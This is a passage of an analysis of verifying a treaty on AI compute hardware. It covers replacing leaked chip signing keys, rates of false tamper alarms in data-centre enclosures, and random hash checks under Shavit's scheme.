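When the key was stolen matters as much as who stole it. Suppose the two sides discover conflicting records on 10 May. The key had leaked by then, possibly years earlier. If both sides signed the log's top hash each day, they can rule out later changes, but they still cannot tell whether the records were genuine when they arrived. The verifier can fully trust a record only if replay or taps support it, or if there is separate reason to think the key was still secret at the time.

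For a chip that can create a new key, replacement could work as follows:

1. Both states mark the old public key as revoked from an agreed date. They keep a copy of it so that they can still check old signatures.
2. Inspectors examine the chip and repair whatever allowed the leak, if they can find it.
3. The chip creates a new key in front of both sides, using random numbers from each.
4. The register links the new public key to the chip's serial number.
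5. The chip's first new record includes the old log's final top hash and the last record number, so that nobody can insert entries between the two logs.

An H100 could not complete the third step, because its identity key is permanent. The host state would have to replace the chip or attach a separate signing device.

Recovery from a large leak would be slow. If a factory leaked the keys to 100,000 chips and each replacement took half an hour, replacing them all would take 50,000 hours, or a year for about 28 inspectors. Until they finished, the verifier would have to depend on taps, cameras and inspections. If the signature algorithm itself had failed, the chips would need a new algorithm before replacing the keys could help.

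### How many disputes would an honest state face?

A small error rate can produce many disputes if the checks are frequent. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 enclosures, each with a sensor that reports once an hour. That makes 876 million readings a year. If one reading in a million is a false alarm, an honest state would have about 876 false alarms a year, or more than two a day.

If a dishonest state tampers with 30 enclosures and the sensors catch every case, the total rises to 906 alarms, about 97% of them still false. The increase would not reveal the tampering, because chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 30 from one year to the next. Tampering with 3,819 chips would raise the total to about 4,700 if the sensors caught every case. Counting alarms therefore works better against large-scale cheating than against an attack on a few chips.

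A dishonest state might prepare to cheat by making false alarms more common. It could repair servers carelessly or cool the building badly for a year, until the verifier came to expect 5,000 alarms. The treaty could set a maximum alarm rate and require the host state to fix the cause whenever alarms exceeded it.

Follow-up tests would remove most of the false alarms. If a second test wrongly confirmed 1% of them, an honest state would face about nine accusations a year. A third test with the same error rate would reduce this to one every 11 years, if the two follow-up tests did not make the same mistakes. They would do so if a heatwave damaged seals and upset several kinds of sensor at once. Extra tests also let more real tampering through. If each follow-up recognised 90% of real cases, requiring both to confirm an alarm would miss 19%.

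Hash disputes would be rarer, because the verifier checks only a sample. The 100,000 chips in Shavit's scheme would produce 3.65 million records a year. If one record in 100,000 had an innocent mismatch, there would be about 37 mismatches a year, but a verifier making 3,200 random checks a year would find one only about every 31 years on average. The verifier should therefore treat a mismatch much more seriously than a single sensor alarm.

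If the verifier could close the data centre after any sensor alarm, even an honest state could not run it. The two sides could instead take only the affected enclosure out of service. With one chip in each enclosure and a week for each investigation, about 17 of the 100,000 chips would be idle at any time.
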